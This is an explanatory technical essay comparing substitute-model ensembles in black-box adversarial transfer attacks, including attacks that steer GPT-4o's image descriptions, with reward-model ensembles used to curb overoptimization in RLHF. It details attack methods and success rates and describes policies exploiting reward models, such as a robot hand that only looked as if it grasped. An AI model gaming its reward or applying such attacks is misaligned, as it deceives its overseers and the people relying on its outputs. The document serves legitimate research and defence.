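# Ensembles of substitute models in transfer attacks and ensembles of reward models against overoptimization

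## Two uses of a model trained to imitate a judge

Machine-learning researchers often train a model to imitate a judge. They fit the model to the judge's past decisions, then use it to predict what the judge would decide about new cases. The judge may be a machine, such as a company's image classifier, which someone who wants to copy it can send pictures and record the answers. The judges may also be people. Chatbot developers pay raters to say which of two replies is better, then fit a model to those choices so that they don't have to ask a person about every reply. Because the imitation is quick and inexpensive to run, its users can search through thousands of candidates for the ones that get the result they want.

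Attackers and developers both search against several imitations of a judge at once, but for opposite reasons. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes an attacker who cannot look inside a classifier, and so builds several stand-ins for it and looks for an input that fools them all, because such an input is more likely to fool the classifier too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes training several models of human preference and rewarding a language model according to the lowest score any of them gives, so that one model's mistakenly high score does not raise the reward. The attacker treats agreement among the imitations as evidence that an error is widely shared, while the developer treats it as evidence that there is no error. If the attacker is right, some of what passes the developer's filter may be what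 is most likely to fool the people whose judgments the models imitate.

### Attacking a classifier through a substitute

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The best-known cases are photographs with faint pixel changes that cause a classifier to report, for example, a yield sign where a person still sees a stop sign. Goodfellow, who says he coined the term, does not require the change to be small. He also judges mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human perception, because people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions too.

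With access to a model's parameters, making such an input takes little more than calculus. The fast gradient sign method works out how the model's loss (its measure of prediction error) changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel one step in the direction that raises the loss:

x* = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Here x is the original image, x* the altered one and ε the size of the step. An attacker facing a commercial service cannot compute that gradient. Security researchers call such a service a black-box target, though the term covers very different degrees of access. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes a strict version, in which the attacker receives only a label for each input.

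"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes training a substitute, a model the attacker can inspect, and attacking that. The researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, which trained a classifier and told them only that its accuracy was 94.97%. They had the classifier label 150 other digits and trained a small network of their own on the answers. Next they shifted each image slightly in a direction to which their network's output was sensitive, sent the shifted images to MetaMind for labels, added them to the training set and trained again, doubling the set each time. After six rounds the substitute got 81.20% of test digits right, well short of MetaMind's classifier. Yet when the researchers applied the fast gradient sign method to the substitute, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images.

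An input built to fool one model had fooled another that wasn't used to build it, which the field calls transfer. A second substitute, started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, was only 67.00% accurate, yet 78.72% of its adversarial images still fooled MetaMind's classifier. Images built with simpler substitutes fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google even more often, at rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. Handwritten digits are easy material, however, and the attacks on MetaMind could change each pixel by 30% of its full range, which is a large change even if the digits stay legible. Transfer rates also depend on which inputs are counted. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only inputs that fooled the substitute first, whereas Papernot and colleagues count every image they altered.

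The quality of a substitute depends on how closely its boundaries between classes match the target's, rather than on its accuracy. In a companion experiment on traffic signs, adversarial images produced with a substitute that classified 60.12% of signs correctly transferred as well as, or better than, those produced with substitutes that classified 71.42% correctly. Because a substitute is trained on the target's answers, a faithful one learns the same mistake when the target misclassifies a digit.

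### Training a language model against a reward model

Reward models are also trained on a record of somebody's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. A reward model learns from many thousands of such choices to score any response with a single number. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final output layer with one that outputs this score.

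The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, raters should pick A half the time. If A leads by one point, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

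There are two common ways to use the finished reward model. In best-of-n, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself (the "policy", in the jargon), so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from anything the raters saw, so developers subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model:

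objective = average score − τ · KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that the new policy assigns to responses have moved from those of the old one. It is zero when nothing has changed, and τ sets how heavily it is penalized. Best-of-n also has a KL, because keeping only the highest-scoring response changes which responses come out, even though the language model stays the same. This KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand draws and only about 10 for 60,000.

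Liu and colleagues call the reward model a surrogate objective. The attack literature also calls substitute models "surrogates", and the two kinds of model have more in common than the name.

| | Attack through a substitute | Training on a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | the target classifier | human raters |
| Record of its decisions | labels returned for chosen inputs | choices between two responses |
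| Fitted model | substitute | reward model |
| Search against that model | gradient steps on the input | best-of-n or reinforcement learning |
| Result wanted | the judge gets it wrong | the judge approves, and with good reason |

Only the last row of the table separates the columns by purpose, and the search procedure does not depend on purpose. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, states that when a reward model supplies the training signal, exploiting it is part of the training objective. A response that the reward model overrates receives the same reward as one that deserves that score. The article adds that the system may instead learn to trick the human, which is a different failure.

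### Overoptimization and the gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. This would have taken an enormous number of new human labels, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It scored pairs of responses and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimized a language model against each small model and scored its responses with the gold model.

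The gold score rose at first, flattened, and then fell while the small model's score went on climbing. Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains in the learned score no longer improve, or begin to harm, what the score stands for. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α stands for the early gains and β for the damage that catches up with them. The curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is back where it started, with nothing to show for the effort. The researchers chose this formula from runs of up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted runs of up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), fitted better. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons helped too, though below about 2,000 comparisons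 no reward model did much better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike anything in the training data. If longer answers were always better among the training examples, a reward model may keep adding points for length far beyond the length at which it helps. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Independent noise in the learned score would not explain the fall if both the noise and the gold score were normally distributed. Picking the highest learned scores would then select partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the real gain would be a fixed fraction of the apparent one, equal to the variance of the gold score divided by the total variance. That fraction is less than one but never negative, so the noise would reduce the gain without turning it into a loss.

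In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early, and at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was about the same with or without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the settings. In a similar set-up with a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues could remove overoptimization with a large enough penalty, but this significantly reduced final performance.

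Researchers still use gold models. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory treats the quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and predicts that further optimization helps only while the KL divergence stays below about the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling that limit therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

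### True quality, the raters' verdict and the score

Calling a reward model "wrong" is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks whether 221 is prime. Response A says it is, and shows that 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 don't divide it. Response B says it probably isn't, since 13 times 17 seems to be 221. B is correct, but a rater in a hurry sees a clear argument next to a hesitant one and picks A.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of raters would also choose A over B. A reward model that predicts the raters' choices without error must then score A higher than B by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Best-of-n with this model will always pick A over B, and adding a second error-free model would not change that, because it would give A the same lead.

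So there are three quantities to keep apart. True quality is how good a response is by the standard the raters are meant to apply, whether or not they notice. The raters' verdict is what they in fact prefer. The score is the reward model's prediction of that verdict. With all three on one scale,

score − true quality = (score − verdict) + (verdict − true quality)

The first bracket is model error and the second is rater error. Liu and colleagues use a single error term for the gap between learned reward and true utility, and call it all reward-model error. This simplifies the algebra, but modelling the raters better can reduce only the model error.

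Published examples do not always show whether an error comes from the reward model or from the labels it was trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes a long, step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem that a reward model placed at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored, although the final answer was wrong and in the wrong format. The score is clearly far too high for the solution's true quality, but a hurried rater might have liked the solution too, in which case part of the error came from the labels. The source of the error is clearer in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which describes a search for responses that leading reward models score highly but that human or AI judges do not prefer. Because these scores disagree with the judges' verdicts, the error comes from the reward model.

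Gold-model experiments cannot show rater error, because the gold model both stands in for the rater and defines what counts as good. The second bracket is therefore zero by construction. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and they point to an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Later studies used noisier labels. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of them, since human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time, and in the noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. Random flips average out with enough comparisons because they favour no particular kind of answer, but if most raters prefer confident answers, a reward model with more data will only learn that preference more exactly. Aouad and colleagues leave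 tests with human preferences to future work.

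## Attacking several substitute models at once

Each attack on MetaMind relied on a single substitute. Two models fitted to the same labels still disagree on some inputs, so an attacker who alters an image until one model errs may find a mistake that only that model makes. Attacking several substitutes at once reduces this risk.

### The objective

Suppose the attacker starts from an image x₀ and wants classifiers to give it some wrong label y. The loss L(f(x), y) is small when classifier f assigns y a high probability. Ideally the attacker would solve this problem:

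minimize over x: the expected value of L(f(x), y) over all classifiers f, with no pixel of x more than ε away from its value in x₀

The expectation covers every classifier the image might meet, including ones the attacker has never seen, so nobody can compute it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, replace it with an average over T substitutes f₁ to f_T:

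minimize over x: (1/T) · [L(f₁(x), y) + … + L(f_T(x), y)], with the same limit on the pixels

This is a targeted attack, because the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success, and the attacker instead maximizes the average loss on the correct label.

Attacking substitutes in place of an unseen target is similar to ordinary machine learning. A developer can't measure a model's error on every photograph, so she fits the model to a sample and hopes that the rest are similar. In an ensemble attack, the attacker adjusts the image instead of a model's parameters, the substitutes are the training sample, and the unseen target is the test case. An attack on one substitute can overfit like a model fitted to one example, doing very well on that substitute but badly on every other model. Adding substitutes corresponds to adding training data.

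### Four substitutes and a fifth model held out

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) had already run the test that this analogy suggests. They used three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They chose 100 photographs that all five models classified correctly. Then they held out each model in turn, built adversarial images against the other four, and tested the images on the held-out model.

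For untargeted attacks, they recorded how often the held-out model still gave the correct label, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For targeted attacks, they recorded how often it gave the label the attacker wanted. The single-substitute columns show the range over the four possible substitutes.

| Held-out model | Still correct, one substitute | Still correct, four substitutes | Wanted label, one substitute | Wanted label, four substitutes |
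|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19–39% | 0% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 13–38% | 1% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 17–34% | 2% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 19–21% | 6% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 5–18% | 5% | 1% | 11% |

Against GoogLeNet, the untargeted ensemble attack did no better than an attack built on VGG-16 alone, although it needed smaller changes to the image (a root-mean-square change of about 17 on the 0–255 pixel scale, compared with about 23). Two models can easily both misclassify a picture, but they are much less likely to give it the same specific wrong label, such as calling a viaduct a window screen. Targeted images built on one substitute almost never made another model give the chosen label, even when larger changes were allowed.

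This experiment used four substitutes, and the held-out model still classified up to 6% of the untargeted images correctly. Goodfellow misdescribes it in his lecture, saying that images that fooled five substitutes always fooled the target. The two models hardest to fool with a chosen label, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, had no close relative among the substitutes, whereas each held-out ResNet was attacked with images built on two other ResNets. With only five models, this only weakly suggests that attacks transfer better when the substitutes include models from the target's family.

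The targeted images did not always succeed even against the substitutes in the ensemble, with success rates from 63 to 99% depending on the model. The objective in this experiment averaged the models' probabilities, so a high probability for the target label on three models could make up for a low one on the fourth.

Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose training data and model they did not know. Of the 100 targeted images made using four substitute models, 18% received a label close to the target, compared with 2% of those made using VGG-16 alone. The researchers judged closeness by eye because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's.

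It is not obvious why these attacks work. The researchers computed the gradient of each model's loss with respect to the image and found that the gradients of different models were nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are nearly always at right angles too, so the gradients looked about as related as random directions. A small step that raises one model's loss should therefore barely change another's.

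The researchers took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped how each of five models labelled altered versions of it. They varied the image along VGG-16's gradient on one axis and along a random direction on the other. Each model recognized the fish only within a region around the original, and the edges of the five regions nearly coincided, so moving far enough along VGG-16's gradient fooled all five models. VGG-16's region also had a small hole near the middle, where very little change to the image fooled VGG-16 but none of the others. This was one photograph and one plane through a vast space of images, but it suggests that averaging over substitutes favors images beyond the shared edge, which raise the loss of all five models, over images in the hole, which raise only VGG-16's.

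### From one substitute to sixty-four

Four is a small training sample, and public collections hold hundreds of pretrained classifiers. For the scaling study, Liu and colleagues gathered 64 of them and drew ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 at random. They attacked seven other classifiers with 100 photographs, asking for one of five labels (cat, car, ship, deer or bird) and changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. The success rate roughly followed

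success rate = α log T + C

so that every doubling of the ensemble added the same amount. Going from 32 substitutes to 64 helped as much as going from one to two. For a given wanted label, the slope α depended on the target's architecture, while C varied with other details of the set-up. Small ensembles scattered widely around the line, since a lot depended on which models happened to be in them. The line must end somewhere, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In untargeted attacks the researchers had to cut the pixel limit to 2/255 to see the line at all before it flattened.

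The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect improvement as the number of substitutes, T, grows. Theorem 1 assumes that the substitutes are drawn independently from one distribution of models. Let x* be the image that solves the ideal problem and x̂ the solution with T substitutes. If x̂ approaches x* as T grows, the distance between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and the gap in expected loss in proportion to 1/T, which are familiar rates for learning from a sample.

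Liu and colleagues say that their models do not strictly meet the theorem's assumption, because the substitutes and the targets are all public models pretrained on ImageNet. Models that share data, and often parts of their design, tend to share mistakes, so the sixty-fourth substitute adds less information than an independent draw would. The researchers therefore treat the theorem as a sign of convergence rather than a derivation of their logarithmic curve.

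The size of the predicted gap is another reason not to rely on the theorem. For the usual classification loss, the paper's second theorem puts the gap at about D/(2T), where D is the number of values in an image and T is the number of substitutes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with 64 substitutes the formula gives a gap of nearly 1,200. The losses in the experiment ran from 0 to about 10. The formula applies only to far larger ensembles, so it can't explain why 64 substitutes work better than 32.

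Shared training data also limits the conclusions we can draw from the logarithmic curve. If many classifiers learn the same shortcut from the ImageNet photographs, an attack that exploits it will transfer among them but may fail against a judge trained on other data. The remaining experiments partly test this, since their targets were less like the substitutes.

Six of these targets had defences, which the substitutes lacked. Two had been trained on adversarial images, and four cleaned up each image before classifying it. The success rate again rose linearly with log T. Enlarging the ensemble raised it by more than 20% against the adversarially trained models, by more than 30% against DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to remove an attacker's changes, and by more than 70% against another denoising defence.

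Other targets were multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures. With ordinary classifiers as substitutes, the line persisted for three such models, but its slope differed greatly between them. The researchers then switched to twelve CLIP encoders, which learn to match pictures with captions, and altered each photograph until the encoders represented it much as they represented a picture of the wanted object. When each pixel could change by at most 16/255, GPT-4o's description mentioned a cat 99% of the time when the attacker wanted one, but a car only 52% of the time. Halving the limit cut these figures to 58% and 22%. The test counted any description that mentioned the wanted object, even if the picture was visibly noisy, and GPT-4o is a model from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. As T grew, the changes also looked more like the wanted object,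 which is relevant to whether they would fool people too.

Adding more substitutes can also stall an attack. The simplest method averages the substitutes' gradients and steps in the resulting direction. If the gradients of T substitutes have equal length and are at right angles to one another, their average is 1/√T as long, which is half the original length for four models and an eighth for 64. Liu and colleagues saw a more severe effect in practice, which they call gradient conflict. With a widely used momentum method, the average gradient shrank towards zero as they raised T to 30, and the search stopped making progress. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinarily trained classifiers have little meaning and point in random directions, so they cancel when averaged.

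Their remedy came from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes each model's loss as a bowl with its lowest point at the image that best fools that model. A transferable image should lie near the bottoms of all the bowls, and the bowls should be wide there, because an unseen model's bowl will probably sit a little to one side and a small shift on a gentle slope raises the loss only slightly. The paper's optimizer favours changes on which the models' gradients agree. The straight line in log T appeared only with optimizers that reduce gradient conflict. Plain averaging also improved with more substitutes, but it fell behind those optimizers. The curve therefore depends partly on the search method, not only on how many mistakes the models share.

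### Why variety among the substitutes helps

Larger random ensembles are usually also more varied, so the scaling study cannot separate the effect of number from the effect of variety. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, partly separated the two by changing the substitutes during the attack. They had 20 pretrained classifiers and built each adversarial image in ten steps, using the average output of several classifiers at each step. They then tested the images on eight target models, four of which had defences.

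Untargeted attacks succeeded 72.6% of the time when they used the same four substitutes at every step, and 88.4% when they used a new selection of four from the 20 at each step. Using all 20 at every step raised the rate to 93.2% but took about five times as much computation. About three quarters of the gain from having 20 substitutes thus came from rotating them, which kept the image from becoming too closely fitted to the particular weaknesses of any four. Developers do something similar when they train a model on a different small batch of examples at each step.

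Mixing architectures also helped, though less. Using four VGG models as substitutes gave a success rate of 65.6%, compared with 73.3% for four ResNets and 76.5% for four DenseNets. One model from each of four families gave 78.5%, only two points better than the DenseNets alone. When Yang and colleagues enlarged the pool from which they drew four models at a time, the success rate rose quickly up to 20 models and more slowly from 20 to 40.

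These results also suggest that gradient conflict is less of an obstacle than it seemed. The 93.2% came from plain averaging over 20 models, with the same kind of momentum method that had stalled in the scaling study. These attacks were untargeted and had a pixel limit twice as large, so they could probably succeed even if more of each step was wasted. With four fixed substitutes, the optimizer from Chen and colleagues reached 73.2%, barely ahead of plain averaging. In a second comparison with a different base attack, it did worse, at 65.1% against 79.0%.

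A theoretical account comes from Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They treat untargeted attacks and define the transferability error of an image as the difference between its expected loss over all models and the highest expected loss that any image within the pixel limit could reach. If the loss is the squared difference between a model's output and the correct answer, then

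expected loss = loss of the average output + variance of the outputs

They call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. An attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible, so for a given average output, more disagreement among the models means a smaller transferability error.

This is a weak argument for varied substitutes, because diversity in this sense can raise the expected loss while lowering the number of models fooled. Say the correct answer is +1 and a negative output counts as a mistake. If two models both output −1, both are wrong and the average loss is 4. If one outputs +1 and the other −3, the average output is still −1 and the average loss doubles to 8, but only one model is wrong. Diversity also contributed little in the paper's own experiments, which used 54 small networks to attack a larger one. The variance was about a tenth of the loss as an attack progressed,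 and on one of the three image collections it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term as the ensemble grew.

A second result from Yao and colleagues makes a better case for variety. It bounds the transferability error for N substitutes without assuming that they are independent. With constants left out, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

transferability error ≤ R + √(log(H/δ) / N)

R measures how closely an attacker could match a random pattern of high and low losses across the N substitutes by choosing suitable images. The less closely the attacker can match such a pattern, the better the losses on the substitutes predict the loss on an unseen model. For standard networks, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. H measures how much the substitutes' parameters depend on one another, so the bound tightens with more substitutes and loosens with more dependence. If the substitutes are copies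 of one model, a condition of the theorem fails and there is no bound, as expected, since twenty copies give the attacker no more information than one. Because the bound is an upper limit, it cannot predict a success rate.

### Where transfer stays weak

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, while vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Attacks built on one kind of model often fail against the other. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) tested images built on a convolutional network called BiT against a large vision transformer. The transformer misclassified 5.7%, 15.5% and 11.8% of them on three image collections, even though these figures are the best of three attack methods for each pair of models. In the other direction, images built on the transformer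 fooled BiT 34 to 48% of the time. Transfer can be much easier in one direction than the other, so a low rate from model A to model B does not prove that they make different mistakes.

Both of these models had trained on a very large image collection and then on a smaller one, so similar training did not guarantee strong transfer. Similar architecture did not guarantee it either. Transfer was mostly higher within a model family, but on ImageNet, attacks transferred between two BiT models of different sizes only 25 to 28% of the time.

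Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, found that models with more similar architectures had more similar gradients. They argue that equal averaging can smooth away the useful part of one model's gradient. At each step, their method therefore tests how well a change computed from one substitute works against the others, and gives more weight to substitutes whose changes work well. With two convolutional networks and two transformers as substitutes, this raised average success by more than 15% over an earlier ensemble method on one dataset of small images. When Yang and colleagues tried it with four convolutional substitutes, it beat plain averaging by about one point. Weighting may be useful mainly when the substitutes differ widely.

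The gap between architectures narrows as the number of substitutes grows. Yang and colleagues used 20 substitutes, all convolutional. Attacks built on four of them fooled a vision transformer 54.7% of the time, and attacks built on all 20 did so 85.5% of the time. Under nearly the same pixel limit, Mahmood and colleagues' attack with a single network succeeded 11.8% of the time on ImageNet. The two studies used different photographs, transformers and attack methods, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, images that fool 20 convolutional networks evidently exploit a weakness that is not unique to such networks.

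All these attacks alter images, including the attacks on multimodal language models. Reward models score text, which an attacker has to change by replacing whole words rather than by shifting pixel values by 8/255 of their range. The logarithmic curve and its slopes come from continuous changes to pixels, so they can't be used to predict how often a written response that scores well with 64 language models would also score well with another.

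## Rewarding only what several reward models approve

Just as an attacker with several substitutes combines their losses into one number to search against, a developer with several reward models must combine their scores into one number for each response before using them in best-of-n or reinforcement learning. If that number is an average, one model's very high score can pull it up, and a search for high scores will tend to find responses where this happens. Some researchers have therefore tried conservative aggregation, which lowers the combined score when the models disagree.

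### Five ways to combine the scores

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives a time and a tip about cold water. Response B gives the same time but repeats it over four paragraphs. Five reward models score both responses, and the fifth has learned to reward length. The table applies five rules to invented scores. In the formulas, r₁ to r_k are the scores that k members give one response, and the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The developer chooses the weight λ, which is 0.5 here.

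| Rule | Formula | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (members' scores) | | 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 4.2 |
| Mean | (r₁ + … + r_k) / k | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Median | the middle score | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, r_k) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | mean − λ · variance | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | mean − √variance | 1.10 | 0.14 |

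B has the higher mean only because of the fifth member's score. A ranks higher under the other four rules. B's median and minimum are the same whether the fifth member gives it 4 points or 40. The last two rules do use that score, but the extra spread lowers B's result more than the extra points raise it.

However, a single member's score can change which response has the higher minimum. If the first member had given A 0.5 instead of 1.0, B would have had the higher minimum, even though the second, third and fourth members would still have preferred A. The two penalties have a different weakness, because they treat a score far above the mean the same as one equally far below it. Suppose four members gave another response 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4, and the fifth gave it −1.2. Its mean and variance are the same as B's, so it would lose to A under both penalties, although four members rated it above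 any score A received.

The right value of λ also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubled, the mean would double but the variance would quadruple, so the same λ would penalize disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean. Penalizing the standard deviation instead avoids this problem because it doubles along with the mean.

### Putting the members on a common scale

These comparisons assume that 1.0 from one member means the same as 1.0 from another, which ordinary training does not ensure. Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry formula, so, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, each reward model can add its own constant to its scores for each prompt:

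r′(prompt, response) = r(prompt, response) + C(prompt)

Suppose the fifth member scored every answer about eggs five points lower. It would then give A −3.4 and B −0.8, the lowest score each response receives. B would have the higher minimum because of the one member that overrates it. B would also rank higher under both penalties, because the fifth member's score for A would now be far from the others. The comparison of means would not change, since both means would fall by one point.

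Eisenstein and colleagues correct for this during training. They add a small term to each reward model's loss:

η · (score of preferred response + score of rejected response)², with η = 0.01

The term is smallest when the two scores sum to zero, so it pulls every member's scores for a prompt towards the same centre. Reward models trained on grades for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, have no free constant, so they don't need this correction.

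Members can also differ in the spread of their scores. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract a constant from each model's scores and divide by a scale factor. They choose both values using examples kept out of the later tests. They note that this overall correction can leave constants that differ by prompt, so a developer may also need to correct the scores for each prompt.

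### The case for caution

Coste and colleagues argue for using the minimum score because it is too high only if every member overrates the response. If each of five members independently overrated one bad response in ten, all five would overrate only about one bad response in 100,000. Members that learn from the same labels are not independent, so this is a best case. The estimate also covers only model error, not rater error.

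The case for the variance penalty is similar. If the members disagree strongly about a response, at least one of them is wrong, and the penalty discourages the policy from relying on whichever gave the high score. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum can limit performance because it is so conservative, though it avoids the need to tune a weight.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, object to penalizing each response separately. Suppose one reward model in an ensemble scores the answers to two prompts 0 and 2, while another scores them 2 and 0. Taking the minimum score for each answer gives the policy an average of 0, although each model alone would give it an average of 1. The paper's method looks for the single plausible reward function under which the policy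 as a whole does worst, and they prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each response.

### Five members and a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in a gold-model experiment. They wanted an alternative to larger reward models, which require larger pretrained language models. An ensemble requires only several short training runs from the same pretrained model.

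The researchers' gold model was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The researchers ran the experiment once with these labels and once with a quarter of them flipped. In the main runs, each ensemble had five members of 44 million parameters, trained on the same data with the same settings. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers gave every member all the data because models trained on less data perform worse, although splitting it between the members would probably have made them more varied.

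They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model with best-of-n, using up to 12,500 responses per prompt. They also optimized it separately with 3,000 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps.

With best-of-n, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero falls on the gold scale. The curves are clearer and show no overoptimization with the minimum or the variance penalty, but with the mean, the gold score eventually fell when the labels were noisy.

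Even so, with best-of-n, most of the benefit came from having five models, whatever the rule for combining their scores. With noisy labels, the ensemble chose a response with a higher gold score than a single model's choice 57.8% of the time using the mean, 58.3% using the minimum and 58.2% using the variance penalty.

Cautious scoring made more difference with PPO. When the ensemble members had 7 million parameters and the labels were noisy, a policy trained on the mean beat a policy trained on a single model 50.8% of the time. Policies trained on the minimum won 57.9% of the time, and those trained with the variance penalty won 59.0%. With members of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance penalty. All these results varied by three or four percentage points depending on which single model the opposing policy was trained on.

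The conservative rules reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it by themselves. Coste and colleagues also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did reduce performance. With the small penalty, the ensembles' results stayed stable even when the researchers extended training to 10,000 steps.

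They also tracked the members' disagreement during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty. The growth under the mean suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that only some members rated highly. The small increase under the penalty is less informative, because the penalty directly discourages variance.

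A developer could not have avoided overoptimization by picking the best single reward model in advance. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. Performance improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

Some of the published answers also show that a policy with a better score can still get facts wrong. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model repeatedly called Seattle-Tacoma a major hub. Policies trained on the minimum and on the variance penalty avoided this loop, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

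### Comparisons in which caution helped less

Eisenstein and colleagues found much less difference between the rules. They trained their reward models on human preferences, instead of a gold model's, for summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. Each ensemble had five members of 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. They used best-of-n to pick one of 64 summaries or one of 32 replies, then scored the winners with a larger reward model.

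The table shows the average scores for ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. Ensembles of separately pretrained members scored higher under every rule.

| Task and size of members | One model | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | −0.244 | −0.220 | −0.231 | −0.186 | −0.177 |
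| Summaries, 770 million | 0.280 | 0.342 | 0.309 | 0.343 | 0.348 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.585 | 0.695 | 0.625 | 0.644 | 0.638 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.627 | 0.615 | 0.604 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 0.730 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.758 | 0.738 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 0.811 | 0.884 | 0.859 | 0.837 | 0.814 |

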